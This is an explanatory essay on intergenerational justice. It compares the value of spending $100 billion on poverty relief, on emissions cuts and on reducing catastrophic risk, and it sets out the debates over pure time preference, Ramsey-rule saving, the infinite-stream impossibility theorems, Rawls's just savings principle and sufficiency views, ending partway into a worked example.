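# Balancing Present and Future Claims: Intergenerational Justice, Discounting and Who Pays to Reduce Long-Term Risks

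## What has to be balanced: present and future people, rich and poor countries

Intergenerational justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy that studies what people living at one time owe to people living at another. It bears on public debt, pensions, natural resources and climate change, and on how much to spend on preventing disasters that could end human history. Economists face the same problem when they work out how much a society should save or what a benefit fifty years away is worth today.

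Campos (2018), in *Intergenerational Justice Today*, traces modern scepticism about duties to the future back to Thomas Jefferson's remark that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". The main replies go back to Edmund Burke, who saw society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. John Rawls gave the first systematic account of obligations to future people in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

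Meijers (2018), in *Justice Between Generations*, points out that "generation" can mean an age group, such as everyone now in their twenties, or a birth cohort, such as everyone born between 1945 and 1955. Disputes about the young and the old may concern either, but the harder disputes, about people who live at entirely different times, always concern cohorts.

### What $100 billion could do

Suppose a group of governments has $100 billion to spend. It could relieve severe poverty now, cut emissions that will harm people over the next century, or lower the chance of a global catastrophe.

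Poverty relief is the easiest of these to price. The World Bank (2026) estimates that roughly a tenth of humanity, some 824 million people, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, on less than $3.00 a day after adjusting for local prices. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) puts the cost of bringing the global rate down to 1% through cash transfers at $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world output. Governments cannot observe what most poor households consume, so the estimate assumes that officials judge need by proxies such as housing materials and that some money goes to people who do not need it. In the 34 countries with suitable surveys, this makes the cost four times what it would be with perfect information. On these figures, $100 billion would pay for about a third of one year. However, the $304 billion estimate uses an older, lower poverty line. Moving to the $3.00 line raised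 costs by 64% in the surveyed countries, and if the same holds worldwide, $100 billion would cover only about a fifth of a year.

*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates that emitting an extra 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 would cause one additional death, on average over the possible outcomes. At an illustrative cost of $100 per tonne, spending $100 billion would avoid a billion tonnes of emissions and prevent roughly 226,000 deaths. The estimate is very uncertain. The high estimate of deaths is three times the central one, and the low estimate is below zero, which would mean that extra emissions prevented deaths on balance.

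The catastrophe figure comes from Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They project that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a quarter of the money achieved a quarter of the effect, $100 billion would cut the risk by 0.025 points, or one chance in 4,000. For a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, that would save 1.25 million lives in expectation. But the 0.1 points is a judgment that nobody can check against survey data. They support it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and to agree that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one of them.

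Poverty relief, preventing catastrophes and cutting emissions all benefit both present and future people. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026), in *End of extreme poverty*, cite lasting effects of cash transfers on children's schooling, health care and household assets, although most of the evidence comes from pilots and small programmes. Burke, Zahid and Diffenbaugh (2026) estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 did $180 of damage by 2020 and will do another $1,840 by 2100. Much of that later damage will fall on people who are alive now, some of them children.

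The choice is also between countries. About 67% of the world's extremely poor people live in sub-Saharan Africa, so most of a poverty budget raised in rich countries would be spent abroad. Climate damage also crosses borders. Burke and colleagues estimate that US emissions since 1990 have caused $500 billion of damage in India and $330 billion in Brazil. Those emissions have reduced US output too, but the losses are much larger as a share of the economy in low-income regions, according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages*.

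The decision affects at least four groups: rich and poor people now, and rich and poor people later. Describing it as "the present against the future" merges them into two and hides most of what people disagree about. A climate programme that taxes wealthy households in Europe and one that raises fuel prices in Malawi could have the same total cost and the same benefits in 2100. Both would count as sacrifices by the present generation, but someone could reasonably support one and find the other outrageous.

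### How future people differ from foreigners

Rich and poor countries make claims on each other as contemporaries, and most theories of justice were developed for contemporaries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* (2026), the philosopher Lukas Meyer explains what changes when the other party does not yet exist.

People who will live in 2200 can give nothing back to anyone alive today. This is awkward for any theory that sees justice as regulating cooperation for mutual benefit. One response is indirect reciprocity, the idea that each generation owes something to its successors because it received something from its predecessors. Campos explains that this suggests a fairly definite standard, which is to pass on at least the equivalent of what one inherited.

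Present people also have one-sided power over future people. They can use up a resource or warm the climate, narrowing the options of people who cannot bargain, retaliate or vote. Rich countries have power over poor ones too, but power among contemporaries shifts, whereas nobody in 2200 will ever have power over the people of 2026. Stephen Gardiner calls the resulting pattern the "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation takes a modest benefit and leaves severe, accumulating harm to everyone after it.

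Some philosophers think this asymmetry determines whether future people can have rights against the living. Under the will theory of rights, a right-holder must be able to demand or waive the performance of a duty, and people who do not exist yet can do neither. Under the rival interest theory, rights protect interests, so future people can have rights because they will have interests that present acts can damage. The interest theory seems to fit ordinary convictions better, since most people believe infants have rights even though infants cannot demand or waive anything either.

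People today also know less about future people than about their contemporaries, though this knowledge does not decline steadily with time. Meyer gives the example that it is safer to predict that a policy will have changed, or a resource run out, by the distant future than by next year. No one can name a person who will live in 2200 or predict her tastes, but she will probably need food, and a duty to protect her means of subsistence does not depend on knowing who she is. Because people today are usually uncertain about the consequences of their actions, they have to weigh risks of harm rather than certain harms.

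Future people differ from foreigners alive today because present choices help decide whether they will exist, how many there will be, and who they will be. The European Commission found that the Erasmus student exchange, with more than 15 million participants since 1987, may have led to over a million births; most of those children would very likely not exist without it. A large climate policy would have the same effect on a wider scale, by changing who meets whom and when they have children. This creates the non-identity problem: a policy can worsen living conditions in 2200 without leaving any particular person worse off, because different people would have existed without it. By contrast, aid to Niger may decide whether a Nigerien child now living survives, but not whether she was conceived.

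### Justice and beneficence

Different kinds of moral reason also support the three uses of the money. A duty of justice is a duty to someone, and whoever breaks it wrongs that person. It can also fall on a particular agent. A driver who wrecks a neighbour's car, for example, owes the repair herself, and someone else paying for it would not fulfil her duty. Reasons of beneficence, which are reasons to do good, need not have either feature. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, take this contrast from T. M. Scanlon and use it to explain why discussion of the far future fits poorly with political philosophy. The usual argument for helping the far future rests on the amount of good at stake, while political philosophers mostly argue about what people are owed.

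Cutting emissions looks the most like a matter of justice, since emitters harm other people and the harm can be roughly priced. Whether poverty relief is a matter of justice is more disputed. Michael Blake and Laura Valentini argue that egalitarian duties of justice hold only among people who live under shared coercive institutions, while Andrea Sangiovanni bases these duties on reciprocity. On views like these, a rich country may still have strong reasons to send money to Malawi, but it has no duty of justice to make the two populations equal.

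The reasons to prevent a catastrophe include both justice and beneficence. People now alive can complain of injustice if their government neglects a pandemic that kills them. If the pandemic also ends the species, the people who would have lived later never exist, so none of them suffers an injustice. Someone who thinks a world with more good lives is a better world can still count their absence as an immense loss. How much weight this reason of beneficence deserves is one of the most disputed questions in the subject.

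However, this contrast does not exactly match the division between present and future people. Schmidt and Barrett imagine a button that would remove injustice in a distant country or prevent it in the far future. It seems that anyone who could press it should, whether or not she has duties to the people it would help, so there may be a general duty to promote justice as well as particular duties to be just. Meyer, by contrast, describes an obligation that the living owe to their predecessors and to each other not to wilfully destroy what earlier generations handed down, even though later generations also benefit.

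### Putting dates and incomes on one scale

Governments that compare costs now with benefits later usually discount, which means that they reduce the value of a sum by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. What remains is its present value. Shulman and Thornley give a worked example. They value the 0.1-point cut in catastrophe risk at $1.27 trillion to Americans if it came at once. If it comes after ten years, and the yearly rate is 7%, its present value is

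$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

Ten years of delay cut the value by about half. The discount rate matters far more over longer periods. If the same benefit arrived after a century, it would be worth about $1.5 billion today at 7% and about $175 billion at 2%, or nearly 120 times as much. An official who chooses the rate is therefore, in effect, largely deciding whether to fund emissions cuts or poverty reduction.

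One reason to discount future money is that a dollar invested today can become more than a dollar later, but well-being can't be invested to earn interest. Schmidt and Barrett report that most philosophers reject giving well-being less weight merely because it lies in the future, even though economists and policymakers commonly discount future income and consumption.

An extra dollar also does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, whether they live in different countries or different centuries. If people in 2126 will be much richer than people today, this is a reason to spend more on people today, and economists build it into the discount rate through the Ramsey rule. But a single growth rate for the world can hide the fact that some people gain little from growth. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* shows that global consumption has risen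 70% since 1990 while people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement. Growth on that pattern would leave some people in 2126 as poor as the poorest are now.

### An open question and five answers

Philosophers have worked more on whether living people owe anything to future people than on what to do when those obligations conflict with what the living owe each other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meyer expressly leaves open how to resolve conflicts between present people's claims of justice and those of more remote generations. He refers readers to newer work, including Darrel Moellendorf's argument that what must be secured for people now, such as freedom from deprivation, shapes what justice requires for people later.

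Schmidt and Barrett set out a research agenda for "institutional longtermism", the view that anyone judging laws and other institutions should often give significant weight to their expected effects on the very long-term future. They ask how that view fits with justice, equality, freedom, legitimacy and democracy. They tentatively suggest, as a line for further research, that the conflicts are less clear-cut than they first appear, partly because unjust institutions may also be bad at correcting themselves.

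Five positions on the $100 billion have serious defenders. Some hold that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. Others think the living must leave each later generation enough for a decent life under just institutions, and that doing so meets the strongest claims on them. A third group accepts duties to all future people but believes these duties weaken with distance, as the ties between generations weaken. Defenders of a person-affecting view put existing people first, because they think bringing more happy people into existence benefits no one. A fifth group would begin with today's poor, arguing that people in severe deprivation now have the most urgent claim and should not have to wait, or pay, for the sake of descendants who may well be richer.

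## The case for giving welfare equal weight at every date

A headache in 2126 will hurt as much as the same headache today. People who give welfare equal weight at every date conclude that preventing the later headache is just as valuable, if the two cases differ only in timing. In economic terms, they set pure time preference, or δ, to zero. δ is the part of the discount rate that gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. Even with δ at 1% a year, welfare a century from now counts for only 37% as much as welfare today, and at 2% it counts for 14%.

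Governments can set δ to zero and still discount money, for instance because later people may be richer. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, distinguishes "pure" discounting of welfare from discounting of money or consumption.

### Why the date should not matter

This position comes from British utilitarianism. Henry Sidgwick held that, from a universal point of view, a person's happiness is worth the same whenever they live. In one of the first mathematical studies of saving, published in 1928, Frank Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination". The economist Kenneth Arrow's *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) explains the principle behind such remarks, which is that a moral judgment may treat people differently only because of properties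 that matter morally. Living later does not seem to be such a property, though being richer is.

In *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992), John Broome observes that few supporters of giving welfare equal weight at every date have felt any need to argue for it, and that Ramsey simply asserts it. Broome starts from a presumption in favour of impartiality, which he takes from the utilitarian tradition, and asks whether any argument for discounting is strong enough to overturn it. Readers who do not share this presumption will want a further argument for equal weight.

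The economist Tyler Cowen argues for equal weight without assuming utilitarianism. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. Living later is better for her and worse for no one, so by the Pareto principle it is the better outcome. But if δ is 1% and the delay is a hundred years, her later life would have to be 2.7 times as good to count for more. Broome gives a similar argument and points out that stored embryos make such a choice physically possible. However, he suspends judgment on the argument, because someone who believes that earlier welfare matters more can reject the Pareto principle.

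Discounting welfare also has strange implications for the past. A constant rate has some appeal because every generation can accept the same rule of giving itself a little more weight than its successors. Broome uses this point against Rawls, who argued that people who did not know which generation they belonged to would never agree to time preference. But the same rule makes each generation give its ancestors more weight than itself. Broome's example is Shakespeare, who seems to have thought literary immortality was a great benefit to an author. If he was right, people can still benefit him by spreading his fame. At a δ of 1%, a unit of welfare for Shakespeare, who died in 1616, would count for about 59 times as much as a unit for someone alive in 2026.

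A government could avoid this by discounting only the future and giving past and present welfare equal weight. But it could then expect its successors to regret some of its decisions. With δ at 2%, a government in 2026 would choose one unit of welfare in 2050 over two units in 2100. Officials in 2100 would count the two dates equally and wish it had chosen the two units, despite having learned nothing new. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves considers this a sign of irrationality, but a milder one than making plans that one expects to try to reverse.

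### Uncertainty, growth and opportunity cost

Most people who discount the future do so for some reason other than the date. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Derek Parfit examines these reasons and argues that each should be counted separately.

The most common reason for discounting is uncertainty. People give distant effects less weight because predictions about them are often less reliable. Parfit replies that an effect can be less likely without being less important if it happens. His example is radiation escaping from stored nuclear waste. At a discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for as much as about 285 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit says more than a billion, which is too high, but his argument does not depend on the figure.) Someone might think that medicine will have found a remedy by then, and that the later deaths are therefore very unlikely. That would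 be a good reason to worry less about them, but it is a claim about medicine that people can check against the evidence. A discount rate leaves the claim unstated and applies the same reduction to effects for which no remedy is likely. Broome keeps the probability of human extinction out of δ for the same reason, although the economist Nicholas Stern included it.

Economic growth gives a reason to discount benefits to future people who will be richer, but not benefits to people living at the same date who have not gained from that growth. *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* (Tarsney 2017) argues that discount rates are unhelpful and misleading for judging climate policy because of its long time horizons and distinctive uncertainties.

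Opportunity cost is harder to separate from time, because money invested today can grow. Parfit considers a policy that will cause some children to be born with deformities. If $100,000 would adequately compensate each child, the government would need to invest only about $38,000 now at 5% to compensate a child born in twenty years. Later deformities are therefore cheaper to compensate. But if the government is not going to pay, perhaps because nobody will be able to tell which deformities the policy caused, the lower cost is irrelevant, yet a discount rate would still make the later deformities count for less. People also cannot reinvest every benefit. If an airport destroys a beautiful stretch of countryside, the visitors who would have enjoyed it next year could not have invested that enjoyment for a later return.

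Parfit allows that a discount rate might serve as a crude rule of thumb. Distance in space also correlates with many things that matter morally, since most people live near their families and fellow citizens. But nobody proposes caring less about the effects of their acts "at a rate of n percent per yard".

### How much people would have to save

If future welfare counts as much as present welfare and investment makes resources grow, people today may have to give up a great deal. A simple model shows how much. In this model, the population is constant, everyone alive at the same time has the same income, and all income comes from capital, which earns a constant annual return R. Each year society saves a share s of its income and consumes the rest.

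If the stock of capital is K, income is RK and saving adds sRK to the stock. Capital therefore grows at the rate sR, and so do income and consumption. Call this growth rate g:

g = sR.

The best saving rate also depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, which economists measure by the elasticity η. Doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar to her by about 65% when η is 1.5 and by 75% when η is 2.

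At the best saving rate, nobody can increase total welfare by moving a little consumption from one year to another. The return on saving must then exactly make up for two things: pure time preference, and the yearly fall of ηg in the value of a dollar as people get richer. This is the Ramsey rule, with the return on capital as the discount rate:

R = δ + ηg.

Replacing g with sR and solving for s gives

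s = (R − δ) / (ηR).

When δ is zero, R cancels out and the saving rate is 1/η. A higher return makes saving more productive, but it also makes later people richer, and the two effects offset each other exactly. η must then be greater than 1, because a value of 1 would imply saving everything and consuming nothing.

With a return of 5%, the best saving rates are:

| Pure time preference (δ) | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
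|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 50% |
| 1% | 53% | 40% |
| 2% | 40% | 30% |
| 3.5% | 20% | 15% |

Arrow cites estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two thirds of income. He calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Ramsey found the same thing in 1928 and admitted the rate was far higher than anyone would normally suggest.

People often object that utilitarianism is too demanding of the rich, who would have to give most of their money to the desperately poor. Greaves thinks the objection is more compelling when applied to saving, because the people who benefit are already better off than the people who pay. In the model, if a society saves two thirds of its income at a 5% return, its consumption grows by 3.3% a year. After a century, its members consume 28 times as much as those who began saving.

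Arrow concludes that δ must be positive, and very tentatively suggests about 1%. But if the problem with a δ of zero is how much saving it requires, a δ of 1% does not solve it. In his own model, with η at 1.5 and a return of 5%, it only reduces saving from 67% of income to 53%. Reducing saving to 20% would take a δ of 3.5%, at which welfare a century from now would count for about 3% as much as welfare today.

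### Replies to the sacrifice objection

Greaves reports that several economists, including Partha Dasgupta, respond by arguing that Arrow's value of η is too low instead of raising δ. With δ at zero, an η of 4 would bring saving down to 25%. However, η also determines how much more an extra pound matters to a poor person than to a rich person alive at the same time. If η is 4, it is worth taking money from someone with £50,000 to give to someone with £20,000 even if 97% of it is lost on the way. Few people who object to saving two thirds of their income would accept this.

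The model itself is also open to question. Greaves notes that assuming more technical progress lowers the best saving rate, because later people become richer whether or not anyone saves for them. The effect can be large. Suppose that technology drives long-run growth, and that capital earns a third of all income and labour earns the rest. Capital, K, must then grow at the same rate as the economy, g, so saving is gK. The return on capital is a third of income divided by K. With no pure time preference (δ = 0), this return must equal ηg, so saving equals a third of income divided by η. If η is 1.5, that is 22% of income. The best rate could be higher for a while if a society started with too little capital, but much of what Arrow found unacceptable comes from his assumption that all income is a return on capital.

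Parfit and Broome reply differently, arguing that even if equal weight did lead to extreme sacrifices, discounting would be the wrong way to prevent them. People believe that no generation should have to give up too much, and that belief has nothing to do with when the benefits arrive. Parfit imagines people who could make the same sacrifice to prevent either a minor catastrophe fairly soon or a major one much later. A limit on sacrifice gives them no reason to choose the minor one, but a discount rate could lead them to prevent it and let the major one happen.

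Broome would instead fix a minimum level of well-being and attach a special penalty to letting any generation fall below it. This treats all generations alike, but it might not satisfy Arrow, since a rich generation could save two thirds of its income and still be well above the minimum. To satisfy Arrow, there would need to be a limit on the share of its income that a generation must give up.

Greaves attributes another reply to several philosophers, who accept that saving two thirds would be best but deny that anyone is obliged to do it. Valuing future welfare equally does not commit anyone to the claim that people must always bring about the most valuable outcome. Someone can believe that a stranger's life matters as much as her own without believing that she must give up her life to save two strangers. Arrow comes close to this reply when he says that people need not fully comply with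 impartial morality. He uses that claim as a basis for a positive δ, since each generation may then favour itself.

Some of this disagreement is about what δ is for. Mintz-Woo counts any difference in weighting as discounting, whatever the reason, and allows that the burden on present people could justify a positive δ. That burden is irrelevant if δ measures how valuable later welfare is. But if officials will follow a formula that includes δ, they may want it to reflect what they can reasonably ask of taxpayers. They should not then use that δ to compare two policies that cost the present the same amount, because they chose it to limit a burden.

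### Problems with an endless future

Equal weight can also leave a society with no best option if the future has no end. In an example from Broome, a society can use a finite resource at full speed for 100 years, at half speed for 200, and so on, and annual welfare rises with the square root of the speed. Full speed gives 100 units of welfare in total, half speed gives 141 and quarter speed gives 200. Slowing down is always better, but stopping gives nothing, so there is no best speed. Broome accepts this and suggests that if the world did last for ever, people might have to settle for a policy that was good enough.

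A more general problem comes from theorems about ranking endless streams of welfare, each of which lists a level for every generation. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out the best-known results. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond published a proof, which he credited to M. E. Yaari, that no complete and consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

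- **Equal treatment (finite anonymity).** Swapping the welfare levels of two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- **Strong Pareto.** If at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, the stream is better.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in a stream cannot make it jump in the ranking. The size of a change is the largest gain or loss to any single generation.

Two streams are enough to show the clash. In both, every fraction between 0 and 1 appears somewhere among the later generations. The only difference is that the first generation has 0 in stream A and 1 in stream B. Now pick out the later generations that have 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and rearrange the welfare levels in B:

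| | First generation | Has 0.01 | Has 0.02 | … | Has 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | … | 0.99 |
| Stream B | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | … | 0.99 |
| B rearranged | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | … | 1 |

Equal treatment makes the rearranged stream exactly as good as B, but no generation in it is more than 0.01 away from its level in A. With a thousand generations the largest difference would be 0.001, and with enough generations a stream exactly as good as B can be arbitrarily close to A. By continuity, A must then be at least as good as B. But by strong Pareto, B is better than A, because the first generation is better off and nobody is worse off.

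Tjalling Koopmans had already reached discounting from a different set of conditions. Lauwers gives a later version of his theorem, which keeps continuity and adds four other conditions. The ranking must place at least one stream above another, and making some generations better off must never make a stream worse. How much one generation's welfare matters must not depend on the levels of the others. And if two streams begin with the same level, removing it and moving every later level one generation earlier must leave their ranking unchanged. Any complete ranking that meets all five conditions adds up some measure of each generation's welfare, with weights that shrink by a constant proportion from each generation to the next. If the weights didn't shrink, a tiny gain for every generation would add up to an infinite amount, which would violate continuity.

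Koopmans did not welcome this result. He said he had an ethical preference for treating generations neutrally, and later called the effect of discounting on distant generations "perhaps a pity, but not a sin".

Broome rejects continuity because Diamond's measure of distance depends only on the largest change for any one generation, not on how many generations are affected. A gain of one unit for one generation then counts as a big change, while a gain of a thousandth of a unit for each of a thousand generations counts as a tiny one. Someone who gives welfare equal weight thinks the two gains are equally good, and so has no reason to accept a measure that treats them differently.

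Greaves reports that Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can combine equal treatment with the remaining conditions if continuity is dropped. But Lauwers and Zame later showed that nobody can construct such a ranking explicitly. Abstract mathematical principles guarantee only that one exists, so no official could ever use it. Lauwers concludes that people should consider rankings that leave some pairs of streams unranked. For example, swaps and the Pareto condition alone rank (0, 2, 0, 0, …) above (1, 0, 0, 0, …), but they do not rank (3, 0, 0, 0, …) against (1, 1, 0, 0, …).

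Discounting has its own problems over an endless future, because it can favour using up a resource over sustaining it. Lauwers describes a society that depends on a forest. It can cut at a sustainable rate and have a welfare level of 0.25 for ever. Or it can hold back for a time at a level of 0.1, cut everything over an equally long period at a level of 1, and have zero welfare from then on. If δ is about 1% a year and each period lasts 80 years, the second option has the higher discounted sum.

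None of these theorems supports the values of δ that economists usually choose. The human future is probably finite, and equal treatment is consistent with the other conditions when the number of generations is fixed. Dasgupta's reply, which Greaves considers perhaps the most powerful in practice, is that any positive δ, however small, avoids the conflict. A rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent a year would be enough, and it would not change any policy.

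### What equal weight implies for the $100 billion

The sacrifice objection is weak when the budget is $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of one year's world output. Someone who gives welfare equal weight at every date would compare uses of the money by how much good each does, regardless of when. On the earlier estimates, emissions cuts would prevent about 226,000 deaths, or one for every $442,000, and measures against catastrophe would save 1.25 million lives in expectation, or one for every $80,000. A death prevented in fifty years would count for only 37% of one prevented today if δ were 2%. Setting δ to zero counts every death in full, which strengthens the case for emissions cuts, but measures against catastrophe still do more good per dollar.

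Poverty relief is harder to compare, because most of its benefits are not lives saved. For $80,000, governments could give $1,000 each to 80 people in extreme poverty, not counting the cost of finding them. A person at the $3.00 line consumes about $1,000 a year, and the money would buy more where prices are low. The choice is roughly between saving one life and doubling the consumption of 80 very poor people for a year. Many people would choose to save the life. But the $80,000 estimate for reducing the risk of catastrophe depends on a judgment that the money would reduce that risk by one chance in 4,000. If the true reduction is a tenth of that, each life costs $800,000, and both of the other uses look better.

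Governments could also invest the money and spend it later. At 5% a year, $100 billion becomes about $1.15 trillion in fifty years. If δ is zero, the delay itself is not a reason against waiting. The case for spending now then has to be that a catastrophe might happen first, and that many of the people whom the money could lift out of poverty today will be dead by then.

Longtermists rely heavily on the claim that preventing a catastrophe is worth far more if it also allows people to be born who otherwise never would be. This is true only if creating a good life adds value in the same way as improving one, and a person can give equal weight to welfare at every date without believing this.

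## The case for leaving every generation enough

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) agreed with Sidgwick and Ramsey in rejecting pure time preference. But he also rejected the heavy saving that utilitarianism can require of poor generations, and thought that anyone who needed discounting to reduce this requirement had started from the wrong principle. He proposed that saving should have a goal, and that justice should not require further saving once a society reaches it.

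### How Rawls arrives at a savings rule

Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing facts about themselves that might bias them, such as their class or talents. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties. They would then accept economic inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and if the inequalities met the "difference principle", which requires that they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

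The difference principle does not work between generations. If saving succeeds, the first generation to save will be the poorest, and nothing that later people do can make it better off. Saving makes it poorer still, so the difference principle seems to forbid saving. Rawls therefore adds a separate just savings principle and gives it precedence over the difference principle. A government should raise the minimum income of its poorest citizens, but not so far that the society can no longer set aside what it owes later generations.

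The people behind the veil choose this principle without knowing which generation they belong to or how rich their society is. They decide what share of output a society should save at each level of wealth. For each level, they consider how much they would set aside for their children and how much they would feel entitled to from their own parents, and look for a rate that seems fair from both sides. Poor societies would save a smaller share than richer ones. Rawls gives no figures and doubts that anyone can yet define exact rates. He counts knowledge, skills and culture as capital, so spending on schools is a form of saving.

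These people have no obvious reason to agree to save anything. Rawls assumes that they all belong to the same generation, although they do not know which. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and no choice made now can change that, so people who cared only about their own interests would save nothing. In 1971 Rawls avoided this result by supposing that the people choosing represent family lines and care about their immediate descendants. The philosopher Jane English objected that this built the conclusion into the theory, and Rawls later dropped the assumption. In his later version, the people choosing need not care about their descendants, but they must choose a principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Since they do not know which generation is theirs, they must follow it too.

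This still leaves a difficulty about the first generation, which saves without having inheriting parents to thank. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, illustrates the choice with hypothetical levels of income and wealth:

| Savings rule | First generation | Second | Third | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's rule | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
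| Continued growth | 1 | 3 | 4 | More than 5 |

People who wanted to make the worst possible outcome as good as possible would choose not to save, because the worst outcome would then be 2 rather than 1. Picchio argues that they should aim for the best possible outcome instead, since the first generation loses little and later ones gain a lot. But people with that aim would choose continued growth over Rawls's rule, and might even keep every earlier generation at 1 so that the last could be immensely rich. Picchio rules this out by arguing that people behind the veil can imagine being the first generation but not the last, so the argument depends heavily on a limit to their imagination. Rawls's original test deals with the case more simply, because people who had to live at 1 for the sake of a distant generation could reasonably complain that their parents had left them too little.

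### What a society owes once its institutions are just

Rawls's rule has two stages. In the accumulation stage, each generation adds to the capital it inherited, until the society can support just institutions and make its citizens' liberties worth having. In the steady-state stage, justice requires no further net saving, but people must still maintain their institutions and the material base that supports them, including by replacing worn-out capital and using non-renewable resources carefully. Lukas Meyer writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Rawls also expects people at this stage to leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they received.

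A society does not need to be very rich to reach the second stage. Rawls thought great wealth was unnecessary for justice and, beyond some point, more likely to be a hindrance. Citizens may go on saving for grand projects if they wish, but their descendants have no claim of justice to this further saving. In the earlier utilitarian model, though, even a very rich society must go on saving at the same rate.

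The rule also limits what a government can impose on the poor for the sake of growth. Keynes observed that the unequal societies of the nineteenth century accumulated capital quickly because the rich invested their income instead of spending it. Rawls held that the benefits to later generations could not justify the hardships of the working class. A defender of that system would have to show that the workers themselves would have been even worse off under any feasible alternative.

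Zero net saving will not always be enough to keep institutions just. Wolf, in *Intergenerational Justice, Human Needs, and Climate Policy*, points out that a larger population may need more capital. If a population grows by a fifth, capital must also grow by a fifth to keep the amount per person the same. Wolf also thinks a society that foresees a threat to its institutions may need to make additional "protective" savings. For example, a country that expects severe droughts would not meet its duty by handing on the same number of factories.

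Some philosophers think saving more than this can be unjust. In *Are generational savings unjust?*, Gaspart and Gosseries (2007) start from the idea that institutions should make the worst-off people as well off as possible, whichever generation they belong to. Once a society has just institutions, any extra money it saves for its successors could have gone to its poorest members. If those successors will be better off than the poorest are today, the money should go to the poorest instead.

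### Enough of what, and how strong a claim

Rawls's threshold is a set of institutions, while other philosophers set a sufficiency threshold for individuals, a level of well-being or freedom that everyone has a priority claim to reach, whenever they live. The best-known definition of sustainable development, from the Brundtland Commission's 1987 report, is similar: the present generation meets its own needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. *Theories of intergenerational justice* (Gosseries, 2008) contrasts this sufficiency reading of sustainability with an egalitarian one.

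Sufficiency views differ in how much priority they give to people below the threshold. Meyer and Roser (2009), in *Enough for the Future*, distinguish two versions:

- In the strong version, people below the threshold have absolute priority. If the threshold is 100, raising one person from 99 to 100 comes before any benefit, however large, to any number of people who already have 100.
- In the weak version, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, but this extra weight shrinks to nothing at the threshold. Large enough benefits to people above the line can outweigh small ones to people below it.

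Meyer and Roser adopted the strong version for relations between generations. Meyer now considers the weak one more plausible.

The threshold also needs a measure of how well off people are. Meijers points out that if the measure were satisfied preferences, a generation could use up the planet's resources and still meet the threshold by teaching its children to want very little. Income and wealth are easier to observe, but two people with the same income can have very different lives, for example if one of them is disabled.

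Basic needs avoid some of these problems, because going without food or clean water harms anyone in any century. In *Basic Needs and Sufficiency*, Meyer and Pölzler defend needs as the right measure and give drinkable water, food and health care as examples. The means of meeting a need can change with technology and culture, even if the need does not. In *Satisfying Future People's Basic Needs*, Schuppert argues that future people should be able to choose among several ways to meet each need. This requires more of the present generation than leaving a single adequate source of food or energy. Using capabilities, the things a person is really able to do and be, as the measure leads to a similar list.

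Egalitarian and prioritarian standards are the main alternatives to leaving every generation enough. An egalitarian might require each generation to be as well off as the last. But if equality is valuable in itself, it is in one way bad for later people to be better off, and in one way good to make a rich generation poorer, even if nobody gains. If only equality within each generation mattered, a future in which everyone was equally miserable would be acceptable.

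Prioritarians care about how badly off people are in absolute terms and give more weight to benefits for those who have less. This avoids the objection to making people worse off for the sake of equality, but it may again demand too much of the present. There could be so many future people that small benefits to each would together outweigh a heavy loss now. The problem mostly disappears if future people will be richer than those who would pay. Meyer also objects that the priority view puts no plausible limit on population, since a very large but poor population might count as a good outcome. A threshold sets some limit, because people should not create more lives than they can enable to go well enough.

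A sufficiency view is attractive because it requires a definite amount from each generation. A generation that leaves its successors without clean water has failed them, but it does not have to impoverish itself so that people who already have enough can have slightly more. The strong version of the view protects present people better than the weak version. Under the strong version, the rich may have to give up everything they have above the threshold, but nobody has to fall below it to help people who already have enough. The weak version does not rule this out. If a benefit to a comfortable person counts for a tenth as much as the same benefit to a deprived one, then giving that benefit to eleven comfortable future people outweighs giving it to one deprived person now. With billions of future people, present people could again face unlimited sacrifice. To prevent this, supporters of the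 weak version would have to deny that comfortable people have any claim of justice to further benefits, or limit how far such claims can add up.

### When not everyone can have enough

Suppose the threshold for having enough is 100. One person alive now is at 30, and two future people will be at 90. A government has 20 units to spend, which could raise both future people to 100 or the present person to 50.

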